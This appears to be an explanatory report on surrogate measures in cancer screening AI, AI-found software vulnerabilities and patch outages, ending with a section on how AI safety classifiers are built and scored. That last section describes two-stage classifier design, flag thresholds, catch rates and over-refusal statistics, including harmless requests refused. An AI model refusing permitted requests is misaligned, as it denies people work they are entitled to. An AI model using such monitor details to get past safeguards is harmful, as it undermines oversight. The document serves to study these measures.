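In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It became a standard measure of quality because it predicts patients' risk of cancer. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley et al., 2014) covered 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that patients would develop bowel cancer before their next examination.

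AI polyp detectors analyse the colonoscopy video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. They clearly raise the detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found a rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the relationship that Corley and colleagues found applied here, this eight-point increase would mean about 22% fewer cancers.

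There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Corley and colleagues compared doctors, and a doctor with a high detection rate probably also cleans the bowel better, looks behind more folds and removes polyps more completely. An AI detector can only point out what is already on the screen, so it may improve one of the habits that protect patients and leave the others unchanged.

The additional polyps are also mostly small. In a 2020 Italian trial of 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found that AI increased the detection of adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres but made no significant difference for larger ones, which are more likely to become cancer. In the pooled trials, doctors found an average of 0.16 advanced growths per examination with AI and 0.15 without, a difference that chance could explain. But the share of patients with at least one advanced growth rose slightly with AI, from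 11.5% to 12.7%, so some of the gain may matter. These trials were too short and too small to compare cancer rates.

In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the detectors, while a panel convened by the medical journal *BMJ* issued a weak recommendation against routine use. The Association's panel cited modelling in which AI prevented 11 cancers and two deaths per 10,000 people but led to 635 additional follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. It had very low certainty in the evidence on the outcomes that matter most. The two panels differed partly in how they weighed a small, uncertain benefit against a more certain burden.

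Detectors might also do harm by eroding doctors' skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that at four Polish centres, doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the fall. But if doctors do lose skill, a trial that compares examinations with and without AI could exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it would be worse than they used to be.

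### Interval cancers in mammography

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, which cut the reading workload by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

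The gain in sensitivity sounds like a large reduction in missed cancers, but the numbers behind it are less impressive.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338 / 420 = 80.5% | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to about 17. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have caused symptoms later or not at all. Even with no reduction in interval cancers, finding 338 cancers would have raised sensitivity to 338/431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers, some of which may be overdiagnosed.

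Most of the additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, so it is less likely that all of them were harmless. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because the next round should find fewer cancers if AI mainly found dangerous ones sooner, whereas the surplus should persist if it mainly found harmless ones.

The rate of interval cancers is a better surrogate than the number of cancers found because overdiagnosis cannot lower it. A harmless tumour never causes symptoms, so finding it cannot prevent an interval cancer. But an interval cancer may have started growing after the screen, so even a perfect reader would not prevent them all. Even a real reduction does not show that fewer women will die, since finding a tumour sooner may not change the date of death.

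The rate of interval cancers is close to a direct test of whether one radiologist with AI can do much of the work of two without missing more cancers, and the trial supports that claim. But the rate is only a surrogate for whether AI-supported screening saves more lives, and the 12% reduction is too uncertain to establish much about that.

### The argument over a multi-cancer blood test

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, looks for chemical marks on DNA shed by tumours. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains that GRAIL uses AI to interpret the marks and predict which organ the cancer is in. In the NHS-Galleri trial, researchers collected blood from the 142,000 participants once a year for up to three years. They tested the samples from half the participants and stored the rest.

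The trial's main measure was the number of stage 3 and stage 4 cancers of 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. Stage 4 cancers have spread to distant parts of the body. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* that they chose late-stage cancer because they could measure it sooner than deaths. They measured the rate of late-stage cancer among everyone in each group, rather than the share of cancers that were late-stage, because finding more harmless early tumours would lower that share without preventing any advanced disease.

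The researchers had expected about 20% fewer late-stage cancers in the tested group. In that group, 706 people had late-stage cancers, compared with 688 in the other group, a rate 3% higher (margin of error from 8% lower to 14% higher). A separate count by stage shows 53 fewer stage 4 cancers in the tested group (341 compared with 394) but 73 more stage 3 cancers (360 compared with 287).

The results also changed from round to round. The table combines these figures with the test's accuracy from *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026). A ratio below 1 means the tested group had fewer late-stage cancers of the 12 types. The last two columns cover all cancers.

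| Round | Ratio, stages 3 and 4 | Ratio, stage 4 only | Positive results that were correct | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.19 | 0.91 | 58.0% | 37.2% |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.78 | 50.4% | 27.1% |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.74 | 45.8% | 26.7% |

Sasieni and colleagues offer a hopeful explanation. The first round may have found many existing stage 3 cancers that would have reached stage 4 before anyone noticed them. It may also have found cancers whose counterparts in the untested group have not yet caused symptoms and will be diagnosed later. In that case, lead time would have made the test look worse, because the trial counted the tested group's cancers earlier. Longer follow-up would then narrow the gap in stage 3 cancers.

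Prentice's criteria help explain why the combined measure is a poor guide here. Stage 4 cancers made up 49% of late-stage cancers in the tested group and 58% in the other. Stage 4 is more deadly than stage 3, so a late-stage diagnosis may carry a lower risk of death in the tested group. Combining the stages would hide any benefit from moving a cancer from stage 4 to stage 3. Counting only stage 4 could overstate that benefit, because many people with stage 3 cancer also die. If a cancer has already spread undetected, finding it at stage 3 may not save the patient.

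The fall in stage 4 cancers is also uncertain. Over all three rounds it was 14%, with a margin of error from a 26% fall to no change. The researchers had planned to report this measure, but under their rules, formal testing stopped once the main measure failed. The 26% fall in the third round is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is one of many comparisons and a few of those will look good by chance. The relationship between stage and death also varies by cancer. *Deceptive Measures of "Success" in Early Cancer Detection* (2024) cites two reviews that found late-stage disease a reasonable proxy for deaths from lung cancer and possibly breast cancer. One of them found it less reliable for prostate cancer.

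Measures of detection made the test look far more successful. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) credits the test with a roughly four- to sevenfold increase in the number of cancers found, compared with standard care. The trial by Sasieni and colleagues shows how such a figure can arise. Screening of any kind found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the other, about four times as many. But including cancers that doctors found in other ways, the totals were 3,637 and 3,400, a difference of 7%. Even without the test, doctors would apparently have diagnosed most of the additional cancers found by screening during the trial.

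Finding those cancers sooner may still have helped. Diagnoses after emergency visits fell by 21%, and patients diagnosed that way tend to do worse than others with the same type and stage of cancer. The number of emergency diagnoses is also a surrogate, however. The researchers will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last blood test, but the trial is too small to detect a modest reduction reliably.

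In September 2026 an FDA advisory panel voted on the same evidence. GRAIL reports that the panel voted 10–0 that the test was safe, 6–4 that it was effective, and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA does not have to follow this advice. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial whose answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no.'" The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reports that Anthony Letai, the director of the National Cancer Institute, also thinks the data do not support widespread use.

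### The price of waiting

Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. McGill University notes that a trial designed to count deaths would take at least a decade. If the test works, people it could have saved will die in the meantime. Investors may not wait that long, and the technology may be obsolete by the time the results arrive. Obsolescence is a bigger problem for AI, because developers often replace a model within months, and the version tested might no longer be in use when a ten-year trial ended.

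*Modelled impact of a multi-cancer early detection screening programme on cancer treatment* cites a prediction that yearly multi-cancer testing in England could prevent 74 cancer deaths per 100,000 people if patients receive good, timely treatment. If that were correct, withholding the test from a million people would result in 740 preventable deaths. But the prediction depends on assumptions about how testing would shift cancers to earlier stages, and the shift in the NHS-Galleri trial was smaller and slower than the simulations used to plan the trial had projected. If the test does not reduce deaths, waiting causes no additional deaths and spares people expense, worry and unnecessary treatment. The delay argument therefore depends on how likely the test is to reduce deaths, which a surrogate leaves uncertain.

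Weir and Taylor recommend a compromise in which regulators and health services approve more treatments conditionally, based on a surrogate, then reassess them after trials that measure outcomes. For example, Fleming and DeMets report that the FDA approved the heart-failure drug flosequinan because it helped some patients to exercise, but required a further trial that counted deaths. Mortality was 43% higher with the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it, but some patients had already taken it. An AI developer could agree to a similar condition, though changing the model during the follow-up would weaken the result.

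### When the surrogate becomes a target

Developers use surrogates to build systems as well as to judge finished ones. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI neglects what happens to patients after treatment. They examined the training data of general medical models and found that the large language models learn mostly from publications, guidelines and exam-style questions, sometimes with patient records added. Only a few much smaller models, trained on sequences of events in health records, learned from records that link treatments to what happened afterwards. Doctors, by contrast, spend years of training watching the results of treatment. Kaul and Khurshid also criticise benchmarks that test diagnosis or prediction without asking whether patients would do better.

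They recommend using much more outcome data, from both medical records and randomised experiments. The experiments matter more for detection, because records alone cannot show how a treated patient would have done without treatment. Developers would still need surrogates, because they have to adjust a model many times before any patient's outcome is known.

Using a surrogate as a target can weaken its connection with the outcome, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a clinic finds adenomas in 30% of patients and earns more if the rate goes up. Spending two more minutes on each examination would raise the rate to 35% and catch one additional dangerous polyp per 100 patients. An AI detector that is good at finding tiny polyps would raise the rate to 38% but catch no additional dangerous ones. If the clinic wanted the largest payment, it would buy the detector. Two clinics with the same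 detection rate could then have different cancer rates, depending on how each achieved it, and the detection rate would fail Prentice's requirement that a surrogate capture the entire effect on the outcome.

The adenoma detection rate creates another bad incentive because it counts patients with at least one adenoma. Once a doctor has found one in a patient, looking for a second cannot improve the rate, even if the second is more dangerous.

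The same thing could happen in training. If developers penalise a polyp detector equally for every polyp it misses, and most polyps are tiny, the detector will become good mainly at finding tiny ones. Weighting each polyp by its estimated chance of becoming cancer would probably help, but the estimate would be a surrogate too, and the detector would learn any errors in it.

Even without bad incentives, choosing the system with the best score exaggerates the benefit. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a detector, and the correlation between detection score and outcome is 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring version will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected outcome will be only about 1.25 standard deviations above average. The outcome can be worse than this if raising the score also does harm in another way, as the heart drugs did.

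*Deceptive Measures of "Success" in Early Cancer Detection* criticises an English health service plan to increase the proportion of cancers diagnosed at an early stage. About 46% of cancers in England are diagnosed late. Finding another 84 harmless early cancers for every 100 now diagnosed would reduce the late share to 25% (46 out of 184) without preventing any late-stage cancers. Other measures that count a system's own findings, such as the proactive detection rates that social media companies publish, can improve in a similar way.

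Payment based on the number of late-stage or interval cancers in the whole population would avoid this weakness, since harmless findings cannot reduce either number. It could still encourage excessive screening. A screening programme that earned more for having fewer interval cancers could screen everyone more often, and the measure would not count the additional false alarms and overdiagnoses.

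## Vulnerability finders: how many real flaws would have been used in attacks

People run vulnerability finders to prevent losses from attacks. Those losses are hard to total because victims often don't report them or never notice them, so analysts use a surrogate and check whether anyone has seen attackers use a flaw. A flaw with confirmed use in real attacks is called a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of KEVs, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a longer one.

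### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, compared the firm's list of flaws used in attacks with 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of the AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). VulnCheck's figure for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, so Garrity sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely than others to be used in attacks.

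The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is a share of a fixed group of flaws. VulnCheck got the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws it first saw exploited in those six months, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same period. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year.

A fairer comparison is with the share of a year's new flaws that attackers use in that same year. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and 47.7% of them had 2025 identifiers (VulnCheck, 2026). Those 2025 flaws were about 0.9% of the year's CVEs. At that rate, attackers would have used nine or ten of the 1,061 AI-found flaws. They used 14, but chance could explain the difference.

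Garrity also followed Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws. Anthropic counted 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers had used one of those flaws. A finding becomes a CVE only after people check it, report it and publish an entry. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 1,611 of the findings and had not grown since its launch in May. The count of 126 therefore depends on how fast people process the findings as well as on how many are real.

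### Why the counts differ

In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Markovic reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The 141 were still only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, which is about a sixth of VulnCheck's ratio.

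Much of that gap comes from what each organisation counts. Google's 141 flaws all became public and came under attack within the eight months (Greig, 2026, *Google*), so older flaws are missing. In a report on 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group also cautions that it may not know of every attack. VulnCheck draws on 79 sources, some of which specialise in plugins for WordPress, a popular tool for building websites, and a third of its 495 KEVs were in website-management software. CISA's list is narrower. Attackers tried 61 of the 495 flaws on vulnerable machines that VulnCheck runs as decoys, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

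Cisco Talos found that disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) rose by 105% over a year, while the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) on CISA's list rose by 37% (Rosendahl, 2026, *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*). In all three organisations' figures, disclosures grew faster than exploitation.

| | VulnCheck | Talos | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | First half of 2026, compared with the previous half-year | First nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Monthly average for January to August 2026, compared with 2025 |
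| Growth in disclosed flaws | 45% | 105% | More than 80% |
| Growth in exploited flaws | 10% | 37% | 67% |

Google's growth in disclosures can be calculated from two monthly rates. One exploited flaw in 431 implies about 7,600 disclosures a month in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. The 2025 average was therefore below 4,200 a month.

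The pattern resembles thyroid cancer in South Korea, where diagnoses rose sharply while deaths stayed level, except that exploited flaws have also become more common. The parallel is closest for flaws that attackers use soon after publication. Garrity counted roughly 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 that attackers used within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The 31-day limit applied to every flaw, so older flaws did not have more time to be exploited. Early exploitation hardly rose, even though VulnCheck's figures imply roughly 11,000 more CVEs than in the previous half-year. Dontje reports that attackers used only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September advisories.

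Google also found that AI-discovered flaws tend to be more serious. Half of those it identified let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network (remote code execution), compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium.

Google's result is compatible with VulnCheck's because Google measured what a flaw would let an attacker do, while VulnCheck measured whether anyone had exploited it. Google's researchers think AI-found flaws differ from others largely because people often point their AI agents at critical systems. They also warn that public records omit many AI finds, because CVE entries have no standard label for them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*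 that Google treats the confirmed attacks through AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

### Why unexploited does not mean overdiagnosed

Whether a flaw was overdiagnosed depends on what would have happened if nobody had found it. If attackers have used 1.3% of AI-found flaws, that doesn't show that the other 98.7% were overdiagnosed, because all of these flaws were found and announced.

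Some flaws that have not yet been attacked will be attacked later. Of VulnCheck's 495 known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), 304 had been public for more than a month before anyone saw an attack. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often appears long after a flaw is published, so the figures for 2026 will rise.

Patching lowers the share of flaws that are used in attacks. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw and most users install the fix within days, attackers may never use it. Like a tumour that has been surgically removed, the flaw then looks harmless in the statistics, even though finding it prevented attacks.

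Publishing a patch can also make a flaw more likely to be used in attacks. An attacker can compare the program before and after the fix to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. AI speeds up both the comparison and the writing of the attack code.

An AI agent made by Hacktron found such a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more followed within a week. VulnCheck's 14 exploited flaws also include one in BeyondTrust's software, presumably the same one. If Hacktron had not looked, attackers might have found the flaw anyway, or they might never have used it. The 1.3% may therefore include attacks that discovery caused and omit attacks that it prevented.

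Google's monthly figures suggest that patches are becoming more useful to attackers. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days, which attackers use before a patch is available, rose from 8 to 11. The remaining flaws, which attackers first used after the patch came out, nearly tripled from about 2.5 a month to 7, while disclosures roughly doubled. Google's researchers say only that AI tools for analysing patches are a "possible" explanation for the growth.

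VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may be getting faster, but the number of recent CVEs has also grown so much that the median would have fallen even if attackers were no faster.

### A model of rediscovery

An undiscovered flaw does harm only if someone else finds it and attackers then use it. Let r be the yearly rate of rediscovery, which for small values is roughly the chance that someone finds the flaw in a given year. (In the earlier formula for flaws that attackers cannot yet exploit, r was the chance that the software is retired.) Let L be the number of years the flaw would otherwise remain in use, and e the chance that attackers use the flaw once someone has found it. If r is constant, the chance that nobody finds the flaw in L years is exp(−rL), so:

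chance that attackers would have used the flaw = e × (1 − exp(−rL))

Two studies from 2017 give values for r. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examines more than 200 exploits. Each exploit is code that attacks a flaw the software's maker did not know about when the exploit's owner acquired the code. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. The stockpile is the closest software equivalent of a group of untreated patients, because its owners knew about the flaws and left them unfixed.

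Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chromium and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. That corresponds to an r of about 0.2.

The gap is understandable because many people search popular browsers for flaws, often with similar tools, so they are more likely to find the same ones. The RAND study could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so it missed any attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Both studies mostly measure rediscovery by people who report flaws, and criminals may search differently.

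The table assumes that a flaw would otherwise stay in use for seven years and that e is 5%. Both numbers are illustrative.

| r | Basis | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance that attackers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | RAND | 33% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | Herr, Schneier and Morris | 75% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | Assumed, for searchers with better tools | 97% | 4.8% |

In the last row, 32 more of every 1,000 flaws are classed as harmful than in the first row, although the code is the same.

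The 1.6% in the first row is close to VulnCheck's 1.3% only by coincidence. The model estimates attacks over seven years on flaws that defenders never found, whereas VulnCheck counted attacks, mostly over a much shorter time, on flaws that were already public.

Some evidence suggests that r is rising. In November, Stenberg had to deal with 45 AI-generated reports from Anthropic. He thinks that if curl had not asked for them, someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he attributes duplicate reports to several people running the same tools. Attackers can run these tools too. Google has described an attacker who planned to use a zero-day exploit that the company believes was developed with AI, the first such exploit it had identified. If defenders and attackers use similar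 models, the flaws that defenders find will be the ones attackers were most likely to find next.

Once r reaches 0.5, raising it further makes little difference, because someone will almost certainly find the flaw anyway. The result then depends on e. If AI also made attack code so easy to write that attackers used 20% of the flaws they knew about, the chance in the last row would rise from 4.8% to 19%.

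The model treats each flaw separately, but an attacker who loses one flaw to a patch may switch to another, so preventing the use of a flaw may not prevent an attack. Attackers may also already have had as many flaws as they could use, which could explain why early exploitation has stayed near 200 flaws per half-year. If so, patching helps most when it leaves attackers with no easy alternative.

### Does finding flaws pay?

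In 2005 Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* whether the public gains when well-meaning researchers look for flaws. Suppose a researcher finds one and the developer publishes a patch. Attackers learn about the flaw and strike users who are slow to install the patch, doing damage D. If the researcher had not looked, there is some chance p that attackers would have found the flaw themselves. They would have used it secretly at first, doing damage S. Eventually someone would have noticed, the developer would have published a patch, and damage D would have followed anyway. Finding the flaw reduces the expected damage only if:

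p × (S + D) > D

Rescorla argued that p is probably small. If programs contain a very large number of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, and removing a few will barely reduce the total. Rescorla looked at records for four operating systems and found no clear evidence that people discovered fewer flaws as the systems aged. He concluded that the data gave little support for the large effort going into finding flaws, though he did not claim to have proved that effort useless.

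Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with more detailed evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced flaws reported in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years back to the versions that introduced them. About 62% were already present in the earliest version they studied, and people reported these old flaws less often over time, which suggests that fewer were left to find. The decline was slow, since the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. In a 2005 paper, Ozment had found that nearly 8% of a set of Microsoft flaws had more than one independent finder.

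The reply weakens Rescorla's argument but does not settle the question. OpenBSD's developers care more about security than most, so other software may not improve in the same way. The number of reports could also have fallen because people were searching less. Even if the stock of vulnerabilities is shrinking, the attacks prevented may not outweigh those that the patches led to.

Whether finding a flaw reduces total damage depends heavily on p. If every later finder were an attacker, p would be 33% at RAND's rediscovery rate over seven years, and finding a flaw would reduce total damage only if the secret attacks did more than twice as much damage as the later public ones. At an r of 0.5, p would be 97%, and the secret attacks would need to do only about 3% as much damage as the public ones. AI increases D, the damage from public attacks, by helping attackers exploit patches faster. When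 p is close to one, this is only a weak reason not to look for flaws, because the damage would probably happen anyway.

The answer also varies by product. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and Google's researchers note that cloud providers often do so. Attackers then have no patch to study and no unpatched users to attack, so D is close to zero and finding the flaw almost always reduces the damage. The answer is less clear for software that millions of people have to update themselves.

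### Sorting reports at curl

Rescorla's inequality leaves out the work of checking reports and fixing the flaws they describe. That work has grown quickly for cURL, which Stenberg estimates has some 30 billion installations. By May 2026 its security team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). In late October the team received about ten a day for a time, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

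Anthropic's 45 reports came from a free scanning service that curl had joined. Anthropic rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's overall accuracy depends on what a flag means. 41 of the 45 flags were correct if a flag means "this is a defect", but if it means "this is a vulnerability", as Anthropic's email said, only five were correct and the other 40 were false positives. Curl's maintainers have recently become stricter about what they accept as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have accepted more than five of these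 reports a year earlier.

Stenberg writes that AI tends to find problems "that no user ever ran into". Some arise only with unlikely combinations of settings. Others would cause a failure every time, so a programmer would notice at once. Those that count as vulnerabilities are plausible cases of overdiagnosis, and dealing with them can be overtreatment. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says that issuing CVEs for such problems saves no users but makes work for the project and everyone who has to respond. The maintainers cannot simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and have another body issue the CVE.

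Since late October curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. Attackers could also feed newly announced CVEs to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes, as Stenberg has noticed researchers do whenever curl announces new ones.

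The AI reports have included at least one serious flaw. In October curl released a new version early to fix a high-severity vulnerability, along with 21 lesser ones. *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) credits Anthropic with finding the high-severity one, and Stenberg (2026) says that the project had published only two others of that severity since 2021. He argues in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that maintainers should not disregard AI reports, because the reports are typically accurate and ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

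Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. They kept supporting paying customers, but no worried company signed up for a support contract. Stenberg said he did not know whether the pause had helped attackers, but he would be surprised if it had. Under the rediscovery model, if the pause delayed the discovery of ten real vulnerabilities by a month, with r at 0.5 and e at 5%, the chance that attackers found and used any of them in that month was roughly 2%. Curl is so widely used, however, that even one such attack could do great damage.

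Companies can spend far more on checking an AI's findings than on the scan that produced them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, not including any fixes.

That may still be money well spent. Suppose that 11% of those findings were real vulnerabilities, as in curl's batch, and that attackers would have used 1.6% of the real ones. The review would then prevent attackers from using six or seven flaws, at a cost of about $20,000 each. With the 4.8% from the last row of the model, the cost would be about $7,000 each. Many successful attacks cost far more than that. These figures leave out the cost of repairs, and curl's rate may not apply to other software. But even if well over 90% of findings are harmless, searching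 for flaws can be worthwhile. Curl's maintainers bear the burden of checking, though its users get most of the benefit.

### The outages of November 2026

Patches can also do direct harm. In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had failures within days of each other. Microsoft's email and office services went down, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights, customers of several banks had trouble with their accounts, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages.

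The organisations gave limited public explanations. None called its outage an attack, and most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, according to press reports that Stanciuc summarises in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

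The claim that AI-found flaws were behind the outages comes mainly from private conversations. Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for such flaws were to blame. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports a more open statement, though it came from a senator's office rather than the NSA or the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages.

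Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said the volume of fixes pressures staff to install updates they have not fully tested. Both know the industry well, but neither presented evidence about what had failed at a particular bank or agency.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. The administration's statement rules out a common attacker or a failure that spread between organisations, but several organisations could still have made separate mistakes under the same pressure. But a failed upgrade is not necessarily a security patch, and a security patch does not necessarily fix a flaw that AI found. Until the organisations publish detailed findings, the link to AI is plausible but unproven.

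The pressure to patch is well documented. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Suppose each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, independently of the rest. A company that installs 170 fixes in a month has a 1.7% chance of a serious outage, and one that installs 1,400 has a 13% chance. Less testing would raise both figures.

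Steinhauer considers such disruption a necessary phase and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair for a flaw that attackers would have used, but an outage caused by fixing any other flaw is overtreatment, because the repair took down a service that was in no danger.

Organisations can reduce this harm by not treating every flaw as urgent. A recent CISA directive recommends patching according to risk, within as little as three days for the most pressing flaws. It prioritises flaws that attackers already use, can exploit automatically or can reach from the internet, and flaws that would give them a high degree of control. Other patches can wait for testing, but attackers can study them in the meantime. A third of the exploited flaws that Rosendahl counted in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. He takes this as a sign that many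 organisations are still slow to install fixes.

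## Safety classifiers: blocked requests and prevented harm

When a company blocks a request to an AI model, it seldom learns what the person did next, whereas someone may eventually notice and record an attack that uses a software flaw. The company can count its blocks and check whether each one followed its rules, but neither shows what would have happened if the model had answered.

### How developers build a classifier

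Developers of a safety classifier start with written rules, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls a constitution. The rules describe in ordinary language which kinds of content to permit and which to restrict, and developers use them to produce labelled training examples. The rules must also cover permitted content, or the classifier will block too many harmless requests.

A trained classifier scores each exchange between a user and a model, and flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a slower and more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone.

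Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of their classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's real traffic, their finished system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the company's earlier system.

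Those percentages include both correct and incorrect flags. In a million exchanges, the new system's 0.05% is 500 flags and the old system's 0.38% is 3,800. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and each system caught 95 of them, 19% of the new system's flags would be correct, compared with 2.5% of the old one's.

### Catch rates and needless refusals

Developers usually test a classifier on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags (its sensitivity), and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags (its false-positive rate).

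Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and they test it in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with the production classifiers switched off. Anthropic tested the model with and without the written instructions it receives in the company's chat service.

| | Model alone | With the chat service's instructions |
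|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

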